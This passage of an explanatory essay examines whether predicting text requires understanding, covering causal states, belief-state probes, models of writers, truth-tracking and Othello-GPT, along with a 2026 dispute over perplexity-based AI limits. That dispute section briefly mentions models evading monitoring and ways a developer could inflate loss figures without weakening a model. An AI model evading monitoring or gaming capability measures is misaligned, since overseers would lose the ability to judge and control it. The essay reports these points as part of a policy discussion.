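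The split also explains why Sutskever talks about compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text in a smaller file, spending about −log₂ q bits on each token, so the file's size is the model's total loss. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains Shannon's theorem that no method that preserves the text exactly can use fewer bits on average than the entropy. The paper's main finding is that, across many language models, scores on tests of ability rose almost linearly as compression improved.

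Divergence also measures how easily an ideal judge could tell human text from a model's. Suppose the judge knows both sets of probabilities and reads a text by a human. On average, each token gives the judge evidence against the model's authorship equal to the divergence in bits. If the divergence is 0.1 bits per token, then after 100 tokens the judge has 10 bits of evidence, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, therefore equates lowering the loss with lasting longer against the judge in a Turing test. Assuming that more computation would keep lowering the loss at the usual rate, Liu estimated that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP.

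Within three years, models were solving open problems in mathematics with far less compute than that. These models relied on more than pretraining, and a correct proof doesn't have to look as if a person wrote it. Still, the contrast is a reason not to assume that an impressive ability requires a loss close to the lowest possible.

### The even process

Nobody knows the true probabilities for human text, but we can work out by hand exactly what the lowest loss requires for a simpler source, such as the even process.

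A machine with two states, A and B, writes a string of 0s and 1s. In state A it tosses a fair coin. On heads it writes 0 and stays in A, and on tails it writes 1 and moves to B. In state B it always writes 1 and returns to A. A typical string is 0110011110. The machine can write a 0 only in state A, so every run of 1s between two 0s has an even length. The machine's state is a hidden state, meaning a fact about the source of a sequence that affects what comes next but isn't written in the sequence.

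In the long run, the machine spends two thirds of its time in A and one third in B, and it writes 0 a third of the time. A predictor that ignores the past does best by giving 0 a probability of 1/3, and its loss is then 0.918 bits.

An n-gram model that uses only the previous symbol does better. After a 0, the machine must be in A, so 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next and the expected loss is 1 bit. After a 1, the machine is equally likely to be in A or B, so the chance of a 0 is 1/4 and the expected loss is 0.811 bits. The model's average loss is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.811 = 0.874 bits.

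Three symbols are enough to determine the machine's state except after 111, which occurs a third of the time. Half of the time the symbols show that the machine is in A, and the table's loss is 1 bit. A sixth of the time they show that it is in B, and the loss is zero. After 111, A and B are again equally likely, and the loss is 0.811 bits. The average loss is 1/2 × 1 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.811 = 0.770 bits.

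A predictor can instead keep track of the state by setting it to A after any 0 and switching it after each 1. Its loss is 1 bit in A and zero in B, which averages 2/3 of a bit. That is the entropy of the process, so no predictor can do better.

| Predictor | Entries it needs | Loss in bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the past | 1 | 0.918 |
| Table of the last symbol | 2 | 0.874 |
| Table of the last 2 symbols | 4 | 0.792 |
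| Table of the last 3 symbols | 7 | 0.770 |
| Table of the last 10 symbols | 232 | 0.675 |
| Table of the last 20 symbols | 28,656 | 0.6669 |
| Keeps track of the state | 2 | 0.6667 |

No table that uses a fixed number of past symbols can reach the loss in the bottom row. However long the window is, a run of 1s will sometimes fill it, and then the window doesn't show whether the machine has written an odd or an even number of them. Lengthening the window by two symbols halves the excess loss but never eliminates it.

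The best predictor here is also one of the smallest, although people often assume that a shallow predictor would be smaller than a deeper one.

The losses in the last two rows differ by only about 0.0002 bits, so average loss barely distinguishes the two predictors. But after a 0 followed by twenty-five 1s, the state-tracker predicts another 1 with certainty, while the table gives a 0 a one-in-three chance.

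### Causal states

In *Computational Mechanics* (2001), Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield extended this reasoning to a very wide class of processes. They group together all pasts that give the same probabilities to every possible future, and call each group a causal state. In the even process, 0, 00 and 011 belong to one causal state because the same sequences can follow them, and 01 and 0111 belong to another. Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that a predictor can forget everything about the past except its causal state without predicting any worse. They also proved that any other set of states that predicts the future equally well has to make all the same distinctions, and possibly some unnecessary ones.

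The result makes Sutskever's claim precise, but also shows where it is too strong. Suppose the machine had two versions of state A, one painted red and one painted blue, which behaved identically. The paint would be part of the underlying reality, but a perfect predictor would not need to represent it and could not detect it. Likewise, a text carries no information about features of the world that don't affect its words. The lowest loss requires a model to capture only what affects the text, although that includes a great deal, such as who is writing and why.

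The lowest loss also doesn't determine how the model works out the state. In the even process, a perfect predictor must give different probabilities in A and in B, so it must compute the state somehow. It could keep a running record that changes with every 1, or look back to the last 0 each time and check whether the number of 1s since then is even. Both methods give the same probabilities and have the same loss, as the Clock and the Pizza do for modular addition.

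### Belief states in transformers

Sometimes the past symbols don't determine which state the source is in, and the best a predictor can do is assign a probability to each state. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state. Suppose someone starts observing the even process and hasn't yet seen a 0. The machine spends two thirds of its time in A, so the observer's initial probability for A is 2/3. If the first symbol is 1, either the machine was in A, tossed tails and is now in B (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3), or it was in B and is now in A (1/3 × 1 = 1/3). These are equally likely, so the probability of A falls to 1/2. Another 1 brings it back to 2/3, and it keeps alternating between these two values until the first 0, when it becomes 1.

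Adam Shai and colleagues tested whether networks learn such beliefs in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They used a process with three hidden states and three possible tokens. A belief about three states is a set of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. An ideal observer's belief moves from point to point as tokens arrive, and for this process the points form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller and smaller copies of itself.

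Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer only to predict the next token of these sequences. They then fitted a linear map, a simple kind of probe, from the network's internal activity to the triangle, and the fractal appeared. It was absent at the start of training and became sharper as training went on. The training data contained only the tokens, with no labels for the hidden states.

Their second process repeatedly writes two random bits and then the "exclusive or" of those bits. An observer who has worked out where the groups of three begin expects the first and second bits of each group to be coin tosses. The next-token probabilities are the same at both points, so telling them apart doesn't lower the loss on the very next token. The transformer's activity distinguished such situations anyway, although Shai and colleagues had to combine several of its layers to see this clearly.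 One plausible reason is that attention lets later positions reuse what the network computed at earlier ones, so training can favour information that helps with a later token even if it is useless for the next one.

Later work found that a network's design affects how it forms these beliefs. An ideal observer updates its belief one token at a time, each time starting from the last result. A single layer of attention can't do this, because it has to combine information from all the earlier tokens at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that one-layer transformers approximate this updating in parallel, and that in deeper transformers the later layers refine the approximation. By modifying the equations for ideal prediction to account for attention's limit, they could predict the internal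 activity in detail.

These experiments are much stronger evidence than the mathematics alone, because the mathematics describes perfect predictors and these networks are imperfect. They also count against the third step of the sceptical argument, since the networks were trained only on next-token loss. But the researchers chose small processes whose hidden states they already knew, and trained the networks until they predicted very well. Natural text has far more hidden states than any network could track exactly. The linear map, like any probe, also can't show that the network uses these beliefs to make its predictions. Other researchers have tested for this kind of use by intervening on networks trained on the board game Othello.

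### Four senses of "require"

The claim that predicting text requires understanding can mean at least four things, some much stronger than others. The even process makes them easy to tell apart.

| Claim about keeping track of the state | In the even process |
|---|---|
| The lowest possible loss requires it. | True. No predictor reaches 0.6667 bits without telling A from B. |
| Any loss below some higher figure requires it. | True only if memory is limited. With room for seven entries, a table can't get below 0.770 bits, but a long enough table gets as close to 0.6667 as anyone likes. |
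| Training is likely to produce it. | This depends on the network, the data and the length of training, so it takes experiments to find out. |
| It is enough to reach a given loss. | True, but for a loss of 0.770 bits, a table with seven entries is also enough. |

The mathematics proves only the claim in the top row. Hinton makes the claim in the second row, about human text, when he says that understanding is the "only way" to be really good at prediction. Nobody has proved that claim. Proving it would require showing that no shallow predictor small enough to fit in the network's parameters could match the losses of real models. That may well be true, since no network could store every possible sequence of words, but a sceptic could reply that a network can combine millions of shallow clues without storing every sequence.

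Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and infer the row above from the bottom row. If shallow statistics are enough to reach some loss, it doesn't follow that training produced them, since the network might have learned another method that is equally good or easier for gradient descent to find.

Real models aren't close to the lowest possible loss, so we can't learn much about them from a proof about models that reach it. OpenAI's more recent base models predict unseen text better than its earlier ones did, so the earlier ones can't have reached the minimum. Some text also makes the minimum unreachable in practice. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who made the list only had to choose primes and multiply them, but a perfect predictor reads the product first and has to factor it, and no practical method exists for that if the primes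 are long enough. Perfect prediction of human writing would therefore take abilities that the writers never had. Since real models can't factor such numbers either, we can't infer that a model has an ability just because perfect prediction requires it.

### What an average hides

Even if we measure a model's average loss very accurately, we learn little about which abilities produced it. Suppose a model learns to follow detective plots, and the probability it gives to the culprit's name rises from 1/40 to 4/5. This is a 32-fold increase, so the loss on that token falls by 5 bits. If only one token in 10,000 depends on this ability, the average loss falls by just 0.0005 bits. A tiny improvement in predicting commas could lower the average by the same amount.

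A low average loss can also hide failures on individual tokens. If a model's loss is 0.01 bits on each of 999 tokens and 10 bits on one that it gets badly wrong, its average is still only 0.02 bits. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves that, for a broad class of transformers, if a model predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong with very low perplexity. Choosing the model with the lower perplexity can therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

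Even a small reduction in average loss can be large enough for training to act on, because it adds up over trillions of tokens. Whether gradient descent finds the ability that produces the reduction depends on how hard that ability is to learn and what else the network could use its parameters for. A small change in average loss is no evidence that the model has learned nothing important.

### The dispute over perplexity

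How much a model's loss reveals about its abilities became a policy question in November 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI published the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that modern AI gets its intelligence mostly from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other methods mainly harness the result. Pachocki wanted AI companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to pass a limit until they understood their models' behaviour and could monitor it well enough. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

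OpenAI published its own prediction-loss figures for the first time. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, and that new skills came with each drop, first fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open mathematical problems. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the figures are log-perplexities, another name for the prediction loss, calculated with natural logarithms on computer code that OpenAI had held back from training. They can't be perplexities in the strict sense, because a perplexity is never below 1. Between GPT-3.5 and the models that can solve open problems, the loss fell from about 1.43 to 1.15 bits per token, a drop of a little over a quarter of a bit.

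Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. An average can hide a lot, and the loss also leaves out everything the models learned after pretraining, so the small difference doesn't mean that little changed. He concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

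Mowshowitz also warns that losses are hard to compare across models with different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Longer tokens contain more text and are harder to predict, so a tokenizer that produces them raises the loss per token even if the model is equally good. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the published figures correct for this. OpenAI acknowledges that the figures also come from a small amount of test data. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

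Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Loss does not reflect capability gained through reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models using a capability score, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to a proposed AI speed limit, gives the figures. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, a later reasoning model, but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. *The Case Against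 a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss, although their scores are 22 points apart.

Another drawback is that a developer could raise a model's loss without making the model weaker. Ivanov's extreme example, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, is a model that never writes the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could be as capable as you like at everything else. A subtler change is to take a finished model and spread a tenth of its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. This raises its loss by about 0.15 bits per token, roughly half of the improvement since GPT-3.5, but doesn't change its ranking of the possible next tokens. If the model always writes the top-ranked token, it produces exactly the same text as before.

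Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit applied only to pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models behaving in ways that people don't intend. He suggested also tracking what models can do after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

Ivanov tried to measure how much ability can grow while the loss stays the same. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and calculated the loss of the base model behind each one, corrected for differences between tokenizers. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on a capability index from its base model's loss and its release date. The formula accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3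 points a year for the best models with public weights overall. About half of the progress therefore happened without any improvement in next-token prediction. The results were similar whether he measured the loss on code, web pages or other text, which eases the concern that OpenAI had tested its models only on code.

The two sides disagree more about what makes a good limit than about the evidence. Pachocki had asked for limits based on "other measurements" as well as perplexity, and Kaplan accepts that loss predicts the strength of a base model. On the question of mechanism, the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is weaker evidence against Sutskever and Hinton than it looks, because they were talking about what a network learns by predicting text, and o3 owes much of its ability to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger challenge from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who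 remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. If good prediction requires understanding below some particular loss, nobody has yet identified that loss.

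## Predicting text by modelling its writers

The next words in a text depend heavily on who is writing it. A writer's knowledge, mood, skill and aims all affect word choice, but writers seldom state these outright. The writer is a hidden cause of the text, much like the hidden state of the machine in the even process, so a predictor can lower its loss by inferring something about the writer.

Suppose amateur astronomers and astrologers contribute equally to a website, and a post begins "Mercury goes retrograde on Tuesday." An astronomer means that the planet will seem to reverse direction against the stars, and tells readers where to look for it. An astrologer expects a bad week for signing contracts and tells readers what to avoid. For simplicity, assume the next word is always *Look* or *Avoid*. Astronomers write *Look* nine times out of ten, and *Avoid* when they warn readers against pointing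 a telescope near the Sun. Astrologers write *Avoid* nine times out of ten.

A predictor that ignores the writer gives each word a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. A predictor given the kind of writer has an average loss of 0.47 bits. The opening sentence doesn't distinguish the two kinds of writer, but if the next word is *Look*, the odds are nine to one that the writer is an astronomer. Now suppose the post gives a second piece of advice, which again starts with one of the same two words, in the same proportions for each kind of writer. After a first *Look*, the predictor should give a second *Look* a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and its average loss falls to 0.68 bits. Further clues bring the loss closer to 0.47 bits.

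Counting how often one *Look* follows another would also give 0.82. But real posts contain many clues to the writer, and the writer affects many later words. With 1,000 clues and 1,000 such words, a table of every pairing needs a million entries. A predictor that estimates the writer from the clues, then adjusts the words' probabilities to match, needs about 2,000. An internal estimate of the writer is therefore a compact way to lower the loss, but it takes experiments to find out whether training produces one.

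### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas (2022) claims in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models, while predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text. Andreas also claims that these representations affect what the model writes, as a person's intentions affect what they write. If so, a model trained only on text can represent communicative intent, which *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* denied.

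Andreas illustrates the claims with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, A, others believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each article is a list of ten statements by a single author, with no indication of who wrote it. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 of these articles. A probe that read the network's activity at the fifth token of an unseen article identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy.

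Andreas then started the network from its average activity on articles by believers in A, and it produced text typical of those authors 89 percent of the time. The network's articles gave no coherent picture of its world as a whole and could contradict one another, but a single article could keep to one author's views.

Real models do this less consistently. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", and it wrote that she had always made it for the narrator as a child.

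### The mood of a review

In an earlier experiment on real text, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017) trained a network to predict 82 million Amazon product reviews roughly one letter at a time, without giving it the star ratings. The network summarised the text so far in 4,096 numbers, one of which tracked whether the review was favourable. On IMDB film reviews, a cut-off on that one number separated positive from negative reviews with 92.3 percent accuracy. Using all 4,096 numbers raised this only to 92.9 percent.

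Radford and colleagues also held the number at its positive or negative extreme while the network generated reviews. At the positive extreme it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at the negative extreme it produced complaints about broken products and wasted money, with an occasional kind sentence. The network therefore uses this number when it predicts text.

It is less clear that the number represents the writer. It rises and falls within a review, so it may only track the tone of the last few sentences. Shallow statistics can also predict tone well. On 598,000 Yelp reviews, mostly of businesses, a classifier based on counts of sequences of up to five words scored 95.6 percent, slightly better than the 95.2 percent that Radford and colleagues got from their network's representation. But that classifier learned from labelled reviews, whereas the network formed its sentiment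 number without labels.

Large language models have something similar. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that a single direction, meaning one fixed weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, captures most of a text's sentiment. Removing it reduced a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews by 76 percent, which would lower an accuracy of 90 percent to about 60 percent. Removing it only at commas reduced above-chance accuracy by 36 percent, so the model apparently stores summaries of sentiment at punctuation marks.

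Later results are more complicated. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), pushing a model's activity along the sentiment direction changed its output more than pushing it along the other directions tested. Directions for separate emotions also changed the output, but they overlapped so much with the sentiment direction that sentiment may explain some of their effect. According to *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), a single direction may leave out part of how a model represents sentiment.

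### The skill of a chess player

Strong and weak chess players choose different moves in the same position, so an estimate of their skill should help predict a game. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers on 16 million human games played online. The models were given only the written moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without the rules of chess or the players' ratings, and learned to predict the next character.

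Karvonen trained a probe on the model's activity between turns 25 and 35 to tell whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5 percent of the time for the larger model. The same kind of probe scored 69.3 percent on a network with random parameters, because even an untrained network's activity carries some information about the moves. Training therefore accounts for about 21 percentage points of the probe's accuracy.

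To test whether the model uses its estimate, Karvonen averaged its activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones to get a skill vector. Karvonen added this vector to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model played against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish. The table gives the larger model's win rates over 5,000 games per setting, counting draws as half a win.

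| Starting position | Skill vector subtracted | No intervention | Skill vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

Subtracting the vector made the model play worse, which is weak evidence by itself because most damage to a network does the same, although over 98 percent of the model's moves were still legal. The gains from adding the vector are much stronger evidence. Games that open with random moves look like the work of terrible players, and the probe classified 99.4 percent of them as low-skill. Someone predicting the next move in one of these games should expect another bad one. Adding the skill vector more than doubled the win rate, so the model could play considerably better than it had been.

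The vector may also include other differences between strong and weak players' games, such as the positions they tend to reach, so the intervention shows that the model uses something closely associated with skill, but not necessarily skill itself.

### Where a writer lives and what they earn

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could infer personal facts that writers had not meant to reveal. In one example, someone complains about always getting stuck at a junction on the way to work, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

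For the main test, Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled them by hand for eight attributes, including age, income, location and place of birth. They asked nine models to guess the attributes from the comments alone. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5 percent of the labels the researchers were reasonably sure of, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2 percent. It did best on sex, at 97.8 percent, and worst on income, at 62.5 percent. Meta's Llama 2 scored 51 percent with 7 billion parameters and 66 percent with 70 billion.

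GPT-4's accuracy at inferring writers' locations fell from about 86 percent to about 55 percent when software removed names, places, dates and similar details from their comments. Much of the remaining information came from regional slang and other indirect clues. These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, who could also search the web and see which forum each comment came from. The readers may have been wrong about some of the writers.

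Staab and colleagues asked GPT-4, which had been through post-training, about the comments' writers, and used no probes or interventions. Their results show that ordinary comments contain a lot of information about their writers and that a model can extract it on request, but not that a model estimates a writer's income whenever it predicts the writer's next word.

### What characters believe

Writers also describe other people, whose words and actions depend on their own beliefs. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, using short stories in which two characters change the state of two objects, sometimes without seeing what the other does. In a story like these, Maya fills a jug with water while Tom fills a flask with tea in another room. Maya can't know what is in the flask, although the reader does.

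Prakash and colleagues intervened on the model's internal activity and found that it looks back to retrieve information when needed. To answer a question about what a character believes about an object, the model first retrieves an internal tag for the state linked to that character and object. It then uses the tag to retrieve the word for the state, such as *water*. If one character can see the other, another lookback retrieves information about the observed character and updates the observer's beliefs.

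This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of who believes what, at least in these stories. But the stories are short and formulaic, and they state who saw what. Working out what the author of a political speech believes is much harder, and a method that works for these stories may not extend to it.

### When prediction is harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a writer can take more ability than being that writer, so a model trained to predict human writing could become more capable than the people who wrote it. One of his examples is the web page discussed earlier that lists numbers before their prime factors. The writer only has to multiply primes to produce the list, but a predictor has to factor each number.

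Less artificial text can have the same structure. A scientist writes the results section of a paper after seeing how the experiment turned out, while a predictor has to anticipate the outcome. A writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict without pausing to think. Predicting someone's mistakes well requires knowing both the subject and how that person goes wrong. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character but needn't be error-prone herself. Karvonen's chess model is a small example, since it played badly after random openings but could play much better.

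In a reply to Yudkowsky's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a predictor could eventually become much smarter than people, but questioned how much we can learn about models that are far from perfect from the difficulty of perfect prediction. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move before you choose your own. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard, but anyone can win a third of the games by choosing at random.

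Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, objected in the same discussion that people and models both have limited resources and must use them where they reduce prediction error most. Trying to predict someone's random slips would usually waste those resources. Yudkowsky's argument refutes the idea that human writers limit what a predictor can learn. But as Kulveit says, we can infer little about what a particular model will do from knowing what would lower the loss.

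The same economy affects how much detail about the writer is worth modelling. Suppose half of the astronomers in the Mercury example write *Look* 95 percent of the time and the other half 85 percent, and the astrologers are split in the same way over *Avoid*. A predictor that distinguishes these subgroups has a loss of 0.448 bits, compared with 0.469 for one that distinguishes only astronomers from astrologers. The broad distinction alone reduces the loss by 0.531 bits, which is 96 percent of the total reduction.

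A model may therefore get most of the benefit from a rough representation of the writer. This fits the experiments, which found one number for the mood of a review and a single direction for chess skill. Andreas describes the representations found so far as narrow slices of belief and intention. But researchers can only find what they look for, and broad traits are the easiest to label and test, so finer representations may exist too. A finer representation that saves only 0.02 bits could still be useful over trillions of tokens.

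### Whether prediction rewards tracking the truth

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that a model might track truth as a means to better predictions, even though truth is not the goal of pretraining. They disagree with the view that a predictor only needs to know what people say, which might seem plausible because writers contradict each other and are often wrong. They regard truth-tracking as a live hypothesis and remain open to the possibility that models have no representation of truth.

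Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a model with only pretraining has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. A belief is defective if it is false, but such a model's internal states are defective only if they predict the data badly, so a false but simpler picture of the world could serve the model perfectly well. However, they grant that an accurate picture would probably help it predict, and they think post-training that rewards truthful answers can give a model real beliefs. Their argument is therefore mostly about which states should be called beliefs, and it leaves open whether a base model tracks the truth.

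Knowing the truth helps a model predict text where the truth affects what people write, regardless of what they believe. For example, someone who thinks the Earth is flat still reports flight times that fit a round Earth. On other subjects, knowing the truth may help very little. If two schools of economists have argued over a question for decades without settling it, knowing which school an author belongs to helps predict the next sentence, but knowing which school is right may hardly help.

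To find out whether a model tracks truth or only opinion, researchers need statements on which the two differ, but they usually test models on uncontroversial facts. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that with such facts, researchers can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for what most Westerners believe, or for what is easy to verify online.

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|
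| Paris is in France. | Yes | Yes |
| Penguins can fly. | No | No |
| Antarctica is the world's largest desert. | Yes | No |
| People use only a tenth of their brains. | No | Yes |
| 48,317 × 90,211 = 4,358,724,887 | Yes | Hardly anyone has considered it |

The first two statements can't separate truth from popular opinion. The next two can, but they don't separate truth from expert opinion, which is also in the training text. To do that, researchers need claims that nobody is likely to have written down, like the last one, or the results of experiments run after training. If an internal pattern follows the truth on such claims, and changing the pattern changes the model's predictions accordingly, then the model tracks more than what people say.

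Herrmann and Levinstein describe no test that goes that far. They say a belief-like representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. In earlier work, they examined probes that seemed to detect truth with over 80 percent accuracy. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40 and 60 percent, so the probes were detecting something other than truth. Other researchers have swapped a model's patterns for true and false statements, but they also found that the apparent direction of truth differs even between affirmative and negative statements about cities.

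Some behavioural evidence comes from questions that people often get wrong. Andreas describes tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered truthfully about 38 percent of the time. This rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt revealed any answers. The model was therefore not limited to the most common answer, and it adjusted its replies to the supposed author. It may still have been tracking only what careful people say, and nobody intervened on its internal activity to check.

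Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how coherent models' judgements are. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. With the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers explained between 60 and 90 percent of the variation in the others. Smolin and Wilder interpret this number as a degree of belief. However, they did not intervene on any internal representation, and the number could equally be a steady estimate of what a well-informed person would say.

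## Predicting text by modelling the world it describes

The next token in a text also depends on the situation the text describes. In a record of a chess game, a captured bishop can't move again, and in a list of taxi directions, each turn must lead onto a street that exists. Writers rarely restate the positions of the pieces or the taxi at every step, so these positions are a hidden state, and a predictor could lower its loss by tracking them. Researchers call such an internal record a world model, but they disagree about what qualifies as one.

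### What counts as a world model

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people apply the term "world model" to learned simulators, video generators and even systems that only choose actions. Zhu defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. This definition is so broad that it might include a table of word pairs.

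A narrower definition of a world model is more useful here: an internal representation of the situation a text describes, structured like that situation and used to make predictions.

The requirement about structure excludes lists of associations. Suppose a city has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. One could give directions from a map of those stretches or from a list of about 21 million routes, one from each intersection to every other. Both give the same directions until a stretch closes. Deleting it from the map changes every affected route, whereas someone using the list has to find and rewrite each route that used it.

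The requirement that the network use its map excludes maps that a probe can read but that do not affect the network's predictions.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, put this into a formula:

φ(world) = g(internal activity after reading a text about that world)

Here φ picks out some fact about the world, such as whether Anna dropped the glass or the ball, and g reads the same fact from the network's activity, as a probe does. The network contains a world model if the two sides agree, at least approximately. Almost any network would meet this definition if g were chosen cleverly enough, so the paper adds conditions.

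| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| g is simple, for instance a weighted sum. | The probe works out the fact by itself. |
| The model is *learned*: no equally simple function reads the fact from the input. | The fact was plain in the text all along. |
| The model is *emergent*: no simple function reads the fact from the output. | The task was to report that fact anyway. |
| The model is *causal*: some aspect of the output depends on the represented fact. | The network holds the information but doesn't use it. |

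Good predictions alone don't satisfy this definition. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored list of move sequences, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg see no point in saying it has a model of the game. Other researchers define world models by behaviour, which explains part of the disagreement below.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known test uses the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. Black can open at C5, which traps D5 against E5, or at D6, E3 or F4. If D5 were black instead, C5 and D6 would be illegal and F3 would be legal. The legal moves therefore depend on the colour of each disc,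 which may have changed many times during the game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named a square, such as C5. The network received no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are neighbours. In new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. It had not simply memorised games, because a version trained without any game that opened at C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of 0.02 percent.

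Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, were wrong more than 20 percent of the time. Slightly more powerful probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network.

To test whether the network uses this board, the researchers altered its internal activity until the probe's reading of one square changed. They repeated the change at each layer from the middle of the network onwards, because later layers partly undid a single change. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it favoured and legal moves it missed. If its predictions had stayed the same, the average would have been 2.68.

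The experiment also included 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce. The network averaged 0.06 errors per position on these boards, compared with 2.59 if its predictions had not changed. No training game could have reached these boards, so the network can't have memorized their legal moves. This is strong evidence that it computes legal moves from its representation of the board.

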